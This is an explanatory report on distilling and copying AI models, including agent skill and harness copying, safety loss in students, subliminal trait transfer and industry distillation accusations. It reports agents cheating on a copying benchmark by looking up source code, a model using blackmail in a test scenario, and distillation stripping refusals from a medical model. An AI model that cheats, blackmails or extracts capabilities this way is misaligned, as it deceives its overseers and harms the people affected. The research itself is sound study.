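Training on the Qwen teacher's actions raised the student's score by 11 points, and adding the summaries raised it by another 17. A student eight times as large gained only slightly more from the actions alone, rising from 12% to 25%. With Luna, a closed OpenAI model, as the teacher, the smaller student also rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

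These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the student might have learned even more from Luna's exact traces. But they show that a copier still has valuable training material even when the traces are hidden. Calculating what share of the gap the student recovered would require the teachers' own scores.

### When the student passes its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher by imitation alone if the teacher's mistakes vary. Suppose a teacher answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails. A student that learns to give the teacher's most common answer will always be right. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student will probably learn the mistake.

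Sky-T1, one of the 32-billion-parameter models in the s1 team's comparison, beat its teacher by 2.3 points on the science test GPQA Diamond, so its share of the gap recovered is 1.42. But the test has only 198 questions, so the lead is four or five questions and could be luck.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that some students had a lower loss than their teachers. The paper's formula can't describe these cases, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss.

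Filtering can give the student better examples than the teacher would normally provide. Griot and colleagues gave a teacher more attempts when it answered incorrectly, and kept only correct solutions for the training data. The Qwen teacher produced 283,335 correct traces for about 311,000 questions. A teacher that solves a difficult problem 30% of the time, for example, has a 76% chance of producing at least one correct solution in four attempts. Filtering works only if the copier can check the answers, and it gives the student no examples for problems the teacher never solves.

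Using several teachers can reduce the effect of any one teacher's mistakes. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time. If the copier can check the answers, it needs only one correct answer, and at least one teacher is right 97% of the time. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller.

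In Hinton and colleagues' speech recognition experiment, a student trained on the averaged predictions of ten similar models was almost two percentage points more accurate than one of those models alone, though slightly less accurate than the average itself.

Reinforcement learning after imitation rewards the student for succeeding at the task, whether or not the teacher would have given the same answer. The US think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the two kinds of training strengthen each other because a fine-tuned model can solve more of the problems it is given during reinforcement learning. For example, if imitation raises a student's success rate from 1% to 20%, the chance that 16 attempts at a problem all fail drops from 85% to less than 3%.

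In *OPDSearch+*, Wang (2026) tested this combination on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine. The teacher was an instruction-following model with no special training for the task, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which give more information than a text-only service does. Wang found that imitating such a teacher limits the student to the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning then improved the student further, to results that reinforcement learning alone did not reach. The student scored 13.1% higher on HotpotQA and 8.5% higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, two tests that require combining facts from several documents, than earlier models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. These comparisons don't show whether the student surpassed its teacher, or by how much.

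A student may also outperform its teacher in one field while remaining far behind it in others. Lu (2025) notes in *On-Policy Distillation* that smaller models with stronger training often do better than larger, more general models in the fields they trained for. A smaller model may be enough for a company's financial questions, but the company would still need the larger model for everything else.

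## Can an AI agent take over another agent's skills by watching it work?

An agent can learn from another agent even if nobody retrains its model, because its ability to do a job also depends on the parts around the model. Luo and colleagues divide an agent into a model, reusable artefacts and a harness. The artefacts are things the agent can look up or run, such as written instructions, notes on earlier jobs and small programs. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It controls what the model sees, calls tools and handles failures.

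In a hypothetical agent that books deliveries, the model works out what a customer wants, an instruction file explains how to enter an address, and the harness handles cases where the booking system doesn't respond. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to just repeat a request to read data, but repeating a request to write data could carry it out twice. A good harness would therefore check whether the first booking went through before trying again. Someone who watched this could train their own model on the example, add a rule to their agent's instructions, or build the check into their harness. All three would count as agent distillation in the survey, provided the student keeps what it learned after its access to the teacher ends.

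In the earlier agent experiments, the student learned from records of a stronger agent's work, which may not show how to recover from the mistakes the student makes. The teacher can instead give word-by-word feedback on the student's own attempts, though Luo and colleagues note that this feedback can become less reliable as tool errors accumulate.

Instructions are easier to inspect and change than a model's weights, but the instructions that copy the original work most faithfully aren't always the most useful. In AdaSkill, Luo and colleagues study how to turn the work of a team of agents into instructions for one agent. Two agents may need to hand work over to each other, while a single agent can use the same tools without that step. Copying the team's whole procedure can stop the single agent from finding other valid solutions.

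### Instructions that a weak agent couldn't follow

*From Service Access to Capability Theft* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing only a weak agent's instructions could make it match a strong one. The strong agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5, and the open harness OpenHands with either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or MiniMax M3. Both weak agents used OpenHands, one with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model.

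The researchers took 20 jobs from SkillsBench, a collection of realistic tasks that come with written instructions. The jobs included filling in court forms, finding differences between a PDF and a spreadsheet, and planning airport traffic. The researchers used each job's one original task for copying and kept its 29 variants for testing. The agents attempted each variant three times.

The instructions were easy to obtain because the strong agents disclosed them in reply to ordinary queries. The disclosed text worked as well for those agents as the original, but it helped the weak agents much less. The Qwen agent passed 21.1% of the test tasks without instructions and 30.6% with them, while the GPT-5.5 agent passed 80.4%.

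In one of the economics jobs, the instructions said to clean the data, adjust for inflation and calculate a correlation, but they didn't explain how to read the tables. Some tables gave the year only in the row for the first quarter. The strong agent filled in the missing years and checked that the data lined up. The weak agent assigned figures to the wrong dates, so its later calculations were wrong too.

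For each job, Lyu and colleagues collected one successful run by the strong agent, using only what a customer could see, such as tool calls, intermediate files and the results of checks. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared this run with the weak agent's failures and rewrote the instructions to spell out the missing steps. In the economics job, the new instructions included carrying each year down to the following rows and confirming that every year had four quarters. The weak agent kept the same model, harness and tools, and did the test tasks without help from the other two models.

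The pass rates rose sharply in all eight pairings:

| Strong agent | Its own pass rate | Qwen agent, rewritten instructions | Share recovered | Gemma agent, rewritten instructions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 0.99 | 78.3% | 1.04 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 72.8% | 0.87 | 70.8% | 0.85 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 80.2% | 1.03 | 83.7% | 1.08 |
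| OpenHands, MiniMax M3 | 69.6% | 71.9% | 1.05 | 73.9% | 1.08 |

For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the share of the gap recovered is

(72.8 − 21.1) / (80.4 − 21.1) = 51.7 / 59.3 = 0.87

This calculation starts from the weak agent without instructions. The agent could already get the original instructions by asking, so 30.6% is a fairer starting point for measuring what the rewriting added. With that starting point, the share is slightly lower, at 0.85.

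In five of the eight pairings, the weak agent did better than the strong one. But the strong agent was still using the original instructions and might also have improved with the rewritten ones, so the weak agent had not necessarily become the more capable of the two.

Summarizing the strong agent's successful runs was not enough to improve the weak agent much. Lyu and colleagues also tried Trace2Skill, an existing method that turns such runs into instructions. With instructions based on GPT-5.5's runs, Qwen passed 30.4% of the tasks, about the same as with the original instructions. With instructions based on its own runs, it passed 35.0%. The weak agent seems to have needed a description of the particular steps it was getting wrong, which is missing from a record of another agent's success.

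### How much came from watching

The large gains could have come from the strong agent's run or from GPT-5.6 Sol improving the instructions using its own knowledge. Lyu and colleagues tested this on five jobs, with GPT-5.5 as the strong agent. In the control, GPT-5.6 Sol saw the weak agent's failures but not the successful run.

| Agent and instructions | Pass rate on the five jobs | Share recovered |
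|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no instructions | 28.3% | – |
| Qwen, no instructions | 7.0% | 0 |
| Qwen, rewritten after its own failures | 43.3% | 0.66 |
| Qwen, rewritten after its failures and one successful run | 71.3% | 1.16 |

The successful run accounts for 28 of the 64 points that Qwen gained, or about 44%. Some of the other 36 points probably came from the strong agent's original instructions, since the method normally begins with them. The control therefore isolates the value of watching the strong agent, but it doesn't separate the value of that agent's instructions from the value of GPT-5.6 Sol's editing.

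The choice of jobs may also have made watching look more valuable. Lyu and colleagues used five jobs that GPT-5.6 Sol could not reliably do without instructions. A rewriting model that already knew how to do a job could probably explain more of it without seeing the strong agent at work.

Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol can also do the rewriting. On the same five jobs, Qwen passed 70.5% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the rewriting and 73.5% when Qwen3.8 Max did. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also the model behind one of the strong agents in the main experiment, with a pass rate of 78.5%. The study reports no result for a weak agent that rewrites its own instructions this way.

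The main results have a similar selection problem. Lyu and colleagues chose jobs that the strong agent completed with its instructions and the weak agent failed with the same instructions. This makes sense for studying that kind of failure, but it leaves out jobs the weak agent could already do and jobs that both agents failed, so the pass rates don't show how much the method would help with an ordinary mix of work.

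The test tasks were also very similar to the original. A language model proposed the variations, and people reviewed them and checked the finished tasks. When the task was to compare a PDF with a spreadsheet, a variant might change an employee's salary, remove some records or reorder the rows. The researchers excluded changes that needed another tool or altered an essential stage of the work. A checklist based on one successful run should work well for such variants, but it might fail when a customer's next spreadsheet needs a different procedure.

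The weak agent had therefore acquired 20 fairly narrow skills, which could still be worth a lot to a business that does the same job every day. For each job, Lyu and colleagues report an average of one query to the strong agent, $6.32 for the rewriting model and an hour of work, so the rewriting for all 20 jobs would cost about $126. The cost may be understated, since they report an average of 6.34 runs by the weak agent, but their stated settings add up to 11 (one initial run, five before the first rewriting and five afterwards).

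The rewritten instructions were useful to other agents too. Lyu and colleagues tested them on five randomly selected jobs. The Qwen agent that GPT-5.6 Sol had written them for had a pass rate of 79.1%, and Gemma had a pass rate of 72.2% in the same harness. In a different harness, Claude Code, the pass rates were 84.7% for Qwen and 83.3% for Gemma. A copier might need to create the instructions only once and could then use them with a better model or harness.

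### Copying the harness

In *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026), Cui, Yang and colleagues tried to copy the harness without seeing its code or its records of the work. They studied three systems that can divide a job among several agents: Claude Code, Hermes and Oh-My-Pi. They asked each system to solve tasks and describe how it had organised the work. They ran every task several times and kept the details that appeared consistently.

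A coding agent turned these descriptions into a working harness. It then ran this copy on the same tasks, compared the copy's organisation with the descriptions, and proposed changes. The procedure kept a change only if the copy's score on a separate set of tasks didn't fall.

The revised copies came within 2.2% of the original systems' performance with the same underlying models, but resembled them less in how they worked. Cui and colleagues divided each system's organisation of a task into small components and found that 54.2% of them matched, up from 41.8% before the revisions.

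Part of the mismatch may come from the systems' descriptions, which were mostly accurate but covered runs that the request for a description had partly changed. The researchers checked the descriptions against the systems' internal logs, which the copying procedure could not access. On average, 83.3% of what the systems reported matched the logs of the same run, but only 48.4% matched the logs of an ordinary run of the same task without the request.

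Harnesses can also differ without producing different answers. Luo and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a checking agent. In one, the checker reviews every answer. In the other, it steps in only when the other agents disagree. The two may behave identically on routine tasks, so to tell them apart, a copier would need questions that make the other agents disagree. For someone who wants a useful system, the difference may not matter until such a question comes up.

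The 2.2% gap is less impressive than it may seem, because the copy could use the same model as the original and so had much of the system's ability from the start. A competent coding agent might also write a fairly good harness without studying anyone else's. Calculating how much of the original harness's advantage over a simple one the copy recovered would require the same model's score with a simple harness.

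Cui and colleagues also gave the first versions of the copied harnesses to other models. The models' scores on mathematics and computer science tests were on average 6.7% higher in relative terms with a harness than without one, but the effect varied. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 43% on a competition mathematics test without a harness, 52% with the copy of Hermes and 38% with the copy of Claude Code. The test has 30 questions, so the difference between the two copies was about four questions.

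### Rebuilding a program from the outside

A harness is ordinary software, so it matters how well agents can rebuild programs whose code they can't read. *SpecFirst* describes the usual approach as a loop in which the agent runs the original program on chosen inputs, reads its documentation, writes some code, tests it and goes back for more information. The agent decides for itself when the copy is good enough.

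*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 open-source programs to rebuild. The programs ranged from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agents could run each program and read its documentation but had no internet access. They could use any programming language, because hidden tests compared only the behavior of the original and the copy.

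None of the nine models completely rebuilt any of the programs. Opus 4.7 did best, producing copies that passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

The standard was very strict, since a copy had to pass every test and the median program had 770. If a copy had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass them all about 46% of the time. With a 99% chance per test, it would succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts. A copy that fails a few tests may still be useful, although Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works.

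Many agents also stopped early. They could take up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 calls to the model per program, and Opus 4.7 averaged 93. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and cost about seven times as much as Opus 4.7, yet it came close to a full copy less often. The copies tended to have most of their code in one file, with long functions, unlike the human-written originals.

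A second benchmark, MirrorCode, allows much longer attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. MirrorCode has 25 target programs from areas including cryptography, bioinformatics and data compression. A copy must reproduce the original's output exactly on every test, as in ProgramBench.

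The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, according to Import AI (2026). Epoch AI and METR estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. The best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

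Opus 4.7 made no complete copies in ProgramBench but fully copied more than half of the programs in MirrorCode. The programs were different, but two features of MirrorCode probably also helped. One was its larger budget. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program, about one sixty-sixth of the cost of the 14-hour task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many existing software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task.

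MirrorCode also lets agents run their copy on some tests, but keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden. A failed test gives the agent an input where its copy is wrong, much like a counterexample in Angluin's algorithm. In ProgramBench, an agent can compare its copy with the original, but it has to come up with the inputs itself.

Models may remember open-source programs from their training data, which would make copying them easier. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents had rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others where there were signs, though this doesn't rule out that memory helped. Yang and colleagues required a different programming language from the original's, which should make remembered code less useful. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, so the test doesn't settle how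 much memory contributed.

### Copying what appears on a screen

An agent has much less information when it sees only the screen, as in the benchmark *SWE-Recreation*. Agents had to explore 28 websites and 26 Android apps, including Reddit, Google Calendar, a drawing program and Minesweeper, and build a working replica of each. Hidden checklists contained 1,446 requirements in total, such as creating an item and confirming that it appears in another view. The checklists excluded features that need payments, live data or several users.

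The main comparison covered five agent systems and 42 of the applications. A requirement earned 1 point if it worked fully, 0.5 if it worked partly, 0.25 if it was only a placeholder and 0 if it was broken. The best average score was 0.530, and no system fully reproduced more than 22.9% of the requirements. A replica can therefore score near 0.5 even if most of its features only partly work.

An agent could fail because it never found a feature, misunderstood what it saw, or couldn't program the feature. On the websites, browsing and navigation scored highest, while automation and recurring events scored lowest. Features that depend on mathematical relationships sometimes failed even when the agent had found them, because working out the formula behind a calculator's answer is harder than seeing the answer.

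GPT-6 Astra graded the replicas. Four human experts checked 20 samples and agreed with more than 95% of its judgements. The same model had drafted the checklists from screenshots, so it may have missed features at both stages, although a person checked each list against the real application.

### How much of a copying project an agent can do alone

AI agents already do several parts of the work in these studies. GPT-5.6 Sol found the weak agent's mistakes and rewrote its instructions. Cui and colleagues' coding agent went further by building a harness and revising it over repeated trials.

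In both studies, people chose the teacher and the tasks, set the limits, and decided how to measure success. Cui and colleagues also decided in advance on the rule for accepting a change. Neither study tested whether an agent could plan and run a complete distillation project, from choosing the questions to judging the finished student.

Neither project trained a student's weights. An agent that trained a student would have to decide how many answers to collect, which to discard and when to stop training. These choices can make the copy less accurate. Three of Liu and colleagues' methods, for example, became less accurate with a larger query budget. An agent would need to notice such a decline and work out whether the data or the training settings caused it.

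An agent training a student model would also need supervision, because it might cheat. Yang and colleagues repeated their program-copying test with internet access and told the agents not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged 36% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21% of Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks, so these rates are uncertain. An agent told to raise a student's test score might similarly find the test questions and train the student on them, and the student would then score well without having learned the skill.

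## What else does the copy inherit, and what does it lose?

A provider may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block harmful replies. A copier who asks only ordinary questions will rarely trigger either. A student trained on 1,000 helpful answers therefore gets no examples of refusing. If the teacher does refuse some of the questions, the copier will probably discard those replies, because they don't help the student learn mathematics or coding.

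The student may have safeguards of its own, since many copiers start from a model that already refuses some requests, but further training can weaken them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that training on common, harmless data sets has unintentionally eroded models' safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that this can happen even to models that started out relatively safe.

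### The student of a medical model

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) used Meditron-7B, a medical language model, as the teacher. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical data sets and used LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model on 25,000 of the answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or safety labels. Training took 16 hours on one processor, and they put the cost at about $12.

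They then gave all the models 50 harmful medical requests they had written themselves and 5,000 that a language model had generated. An automatic classifier judged whether each reply was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe replies to 50 written requests | Unsafe replies to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA 3 before training | 46% | 47.7% |
| LLaMA 3 after training (student) | 86% | 65.3% |

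The number of unsafe replies to the written requests rose from 23 to 43, too large a change to be luck. The rise on the larger set was smaller, about 18 points. The teacher's figures are harder to interpret. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron refused all but 14% of the written requests, yet the classifier marked 66% of its replies as unsafe, so at least 26 of its 50 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers.

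Jahan and Sun compared the wording and meaning of the models' replies but didn't test whether the replies were medically accurate, so their study doesn't show that the student, LLaMA 3, gained Meditron's medical ability. On the main similarity measure, LLaMA 3 was closer to Meditron before training (0.50) than afterwards (0.42).

It is also unclear how much the teacher contributed to the loss of safeguards. A student trained on only 1,000 questions from one of the data sets gave unsafe replies to 68% of the written requests, so fairly brief training on answering every question may be enough to cause it. Training the same LLaMA model on harmless medical answers written by people would have helped settle this.

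The student can also become more capable in risky areas. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless outputs from a protected model can make it more capable in a dual-use field, one with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from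 a model with no such instruction.

Their main experiments relied on an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models and confirmed the general result. They also tested preferences for politicians. When asked for a favourite politician, a Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Trump.

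Filtering the data for such a trait would be hard. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start with the same weights as their teacher. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the training questions. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. One training step of size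 η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the training outputs at all.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can transfer a preference. Its answer to number questions is a + 2b, and its liking for owls is b. Both weights start at 1, so the number answer is 3 and the liking for owls is 1. Training the teacher to like owls more raises b to 1.5, which also changes its number answer to 4. A student with the original weights then learns to answer 4. Gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a because b has twice the effect on the answer. Training stops at a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, so the student has acquired most of the teacher's added liking for owls without any training on animals.

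In a student from a different base model, the weight that sets its preference for owls might have no effect on its number answers. The student could then learn to answer 4 without any change in that preference.

### How far the effect reaches

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which varies widely in experiments. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and the effect was generally weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers.

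Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA's rank limits how complex a change the added matrices can make. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of replies before learning from a wolf-loving teacher. After training, it did so in 9.1% of replies at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. It also depended on context. The rank 32 result fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training.

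Tang and colleagues dispute the claim that LoRA is necessary for the effect, because they produced it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same base model. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with a preference for a particular animal, then counted how many gave that animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

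| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

All three results are statistically significant, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model, but it was usually far weaker without one. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide.

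Researchers partly understand what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that in text from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens per sequence carried about 67% of the measured preference signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

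A copier of a closed commercial model usually can't start from the same base model, so lists of numbers are unlikely to pass on much. The risk is greater when a company sells a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model and the copier trains the same open-weight model on that version's answers. Text on a wide range of subjects may also carry traits between unrelated models, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

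### Students of a censored teacher

The finance study by Yu and colleagues at CTGT also tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's political censorship along with a useful skill. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an American one. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar event elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

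The difference between the two scores in a pair separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss difficult subjects. These were the average differences for the 76 most political pairs:

| Model | Extra censorship on China-sensitive questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 45.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | −1.4 points |
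| GPT-OSS-120B taught by its own corrected output | 0.3 points |

The student taught by DeepSeek got better at financial reasoning without becoming more censored. But the self-taught student matched its finance score, so the DeepSeek student may have picked up very little from its teacher, wanted or unwanted.

The student also had little chance to learn censorship from its training data. Co-author Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla in *Show HN*, wrote that the data contained no China-sensitive material. Some readers thought this made the result obvious, but Gorlla replied that the purpose was to see whether censorship would transfer through unrelated work. The amount of training was small too. A reader quoted the study as listing 220 training prompts, and Gorlla said the student trained on only about 100 tokens after each corrected mistake.

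CTGT has an interest in reassuring its financial customers about distillation. It published the questions, scoring instructions, evaluation code and weights of a self-taught model with 20 billion parameters. The 120-billion-parameter students are available only through a website that allows a few free queries, so outsiders can rerun the full test on the teacher and the original GPT-OSS model, but not on the most important student. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

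Another experiment from July 2026 had the opposite result. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026), the teacher was a Chinese Qwen model that denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of politically sensitive questions. The student was a small Llama model that denied about 1% before training. Conmy trained it on the teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The student then denied about 35% of the facts.

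The two studies may differ because of how much the students had left to learn. Conmy's student was a pretrained model that had not yet learned to behave as an assistant, and it was trained on the teacher's answers to a wide range of requests. GPT-OSS already had its own way of answering and received brief corrections in one subject. Conmy's work is an informal post that tested censorship with one teacher-student pair. He leaves the cause open but suggests that the remaining political material might explain the result.

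Other traits transferred less consistently. Gemma 4 used blackmail almost every time in a test scenario designed to elicit it. Training on Gemma's ordinary answers raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen model trained on the same answers almost never used blackmail.

Conmy had more success adding good examples than removing bad ones. When he added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model, the Llama student's denial rate fell to about 5%.

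### Abilities the teacher never shows

A teacher can also have abilities that it never displays. Developers sometimes use unlearning to make a model stop showing a particular ability, but a little further training often brings the ability back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student would inherit an ability suppressed in this way.

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then suppressed its Korean. A student with random starting weights learned from the suppressed model's probabilities. They then trained both models on Korean. The suppressed model recovered the language quickly, while the student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern after suppressing multiplication and division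 in a model that could also add and subtract.

A related experiment shows that the student's starting weights caused the difference. Lee and colleagues trained two students to match a model that had never been trained on Korean. One student started with random weights, and the other started as the original bilingual model. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as their teacher, but the bilingual one relearned Korean far faster. So two models can give almost identical answers but differ in what a little training would bring out.

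Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it through distillation. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + αβN

where N is random noise, α controls how much of the original weight is lost, and β controls the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and noise of −1 give 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged suppressed one. More damage removes the hidden ability more thoroughly but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

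The method worked less well on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where the researchers used an existing 2-billion-parameter model. It made that knowledge harder to recover but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining.

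Across these studies, the student tends to pick up behaviour that appears in the teacher's answers, but mostly not behaviour that never appears there, such as a refusal, a suppressed language or a response to a secret password. The main known exception is when the teacher and student share a base model, and Conmy's censorship result may be another.

The pattern applies only to what the student gets from its teacher. Lee and colleagues' student models lacked Korean ability because they started with random weights. Most copiers start with a pretrained model, which may already contain knowledge that the teacher's developer has suppressed in the teacher.

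## What is known about the copying of commercial models since 2024?

Most public claims about large-scale copying come from the US government and the companies that own the teacher models. These claims rely on account records and network data that outsiders can't inspect. Outsiders can still compare the claims with release dates, published research and one another.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI

The first prominent accusation concerned R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The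 article, which argues for sanctions, includes no logs or other data to support either claim.

DeepSeek credited reinforcement learning, which it had used to train an early version, R1-Zero, without example solutions. This account and the accusation could both be true. R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, and its pretraining text might have included answers from OpenAI's models, either because DeepSeek collected them or because people had posted them on web pages. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't determine whether the accusation is true.

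### The disclosures of February 2026

A year later, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, reporting evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

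In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is a request and the model's reply.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |
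| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. It used some of its exchanges for grading, and these probably produced rewards for reinforcement learning rather than answers to imitate.

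Anthropic said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it said it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also said other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. But it didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the identifications.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with trying to copy the best available model, but an ordinary business customer might also switch quickly to a better one.

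Anthropic claimed that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The post includes no test scores to support this, such as a comparison of one of the companies' models before and after training on Claude's answers. Anthropic also used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

### The White House memorandum

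On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote in it that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. He named no companies, so nobody outside government can check the claim against a particular model.

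Kratsios also conceded, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models developed through such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This agrees with the experiments on broad tests, where students usually recovered only part of their teachers' lead.

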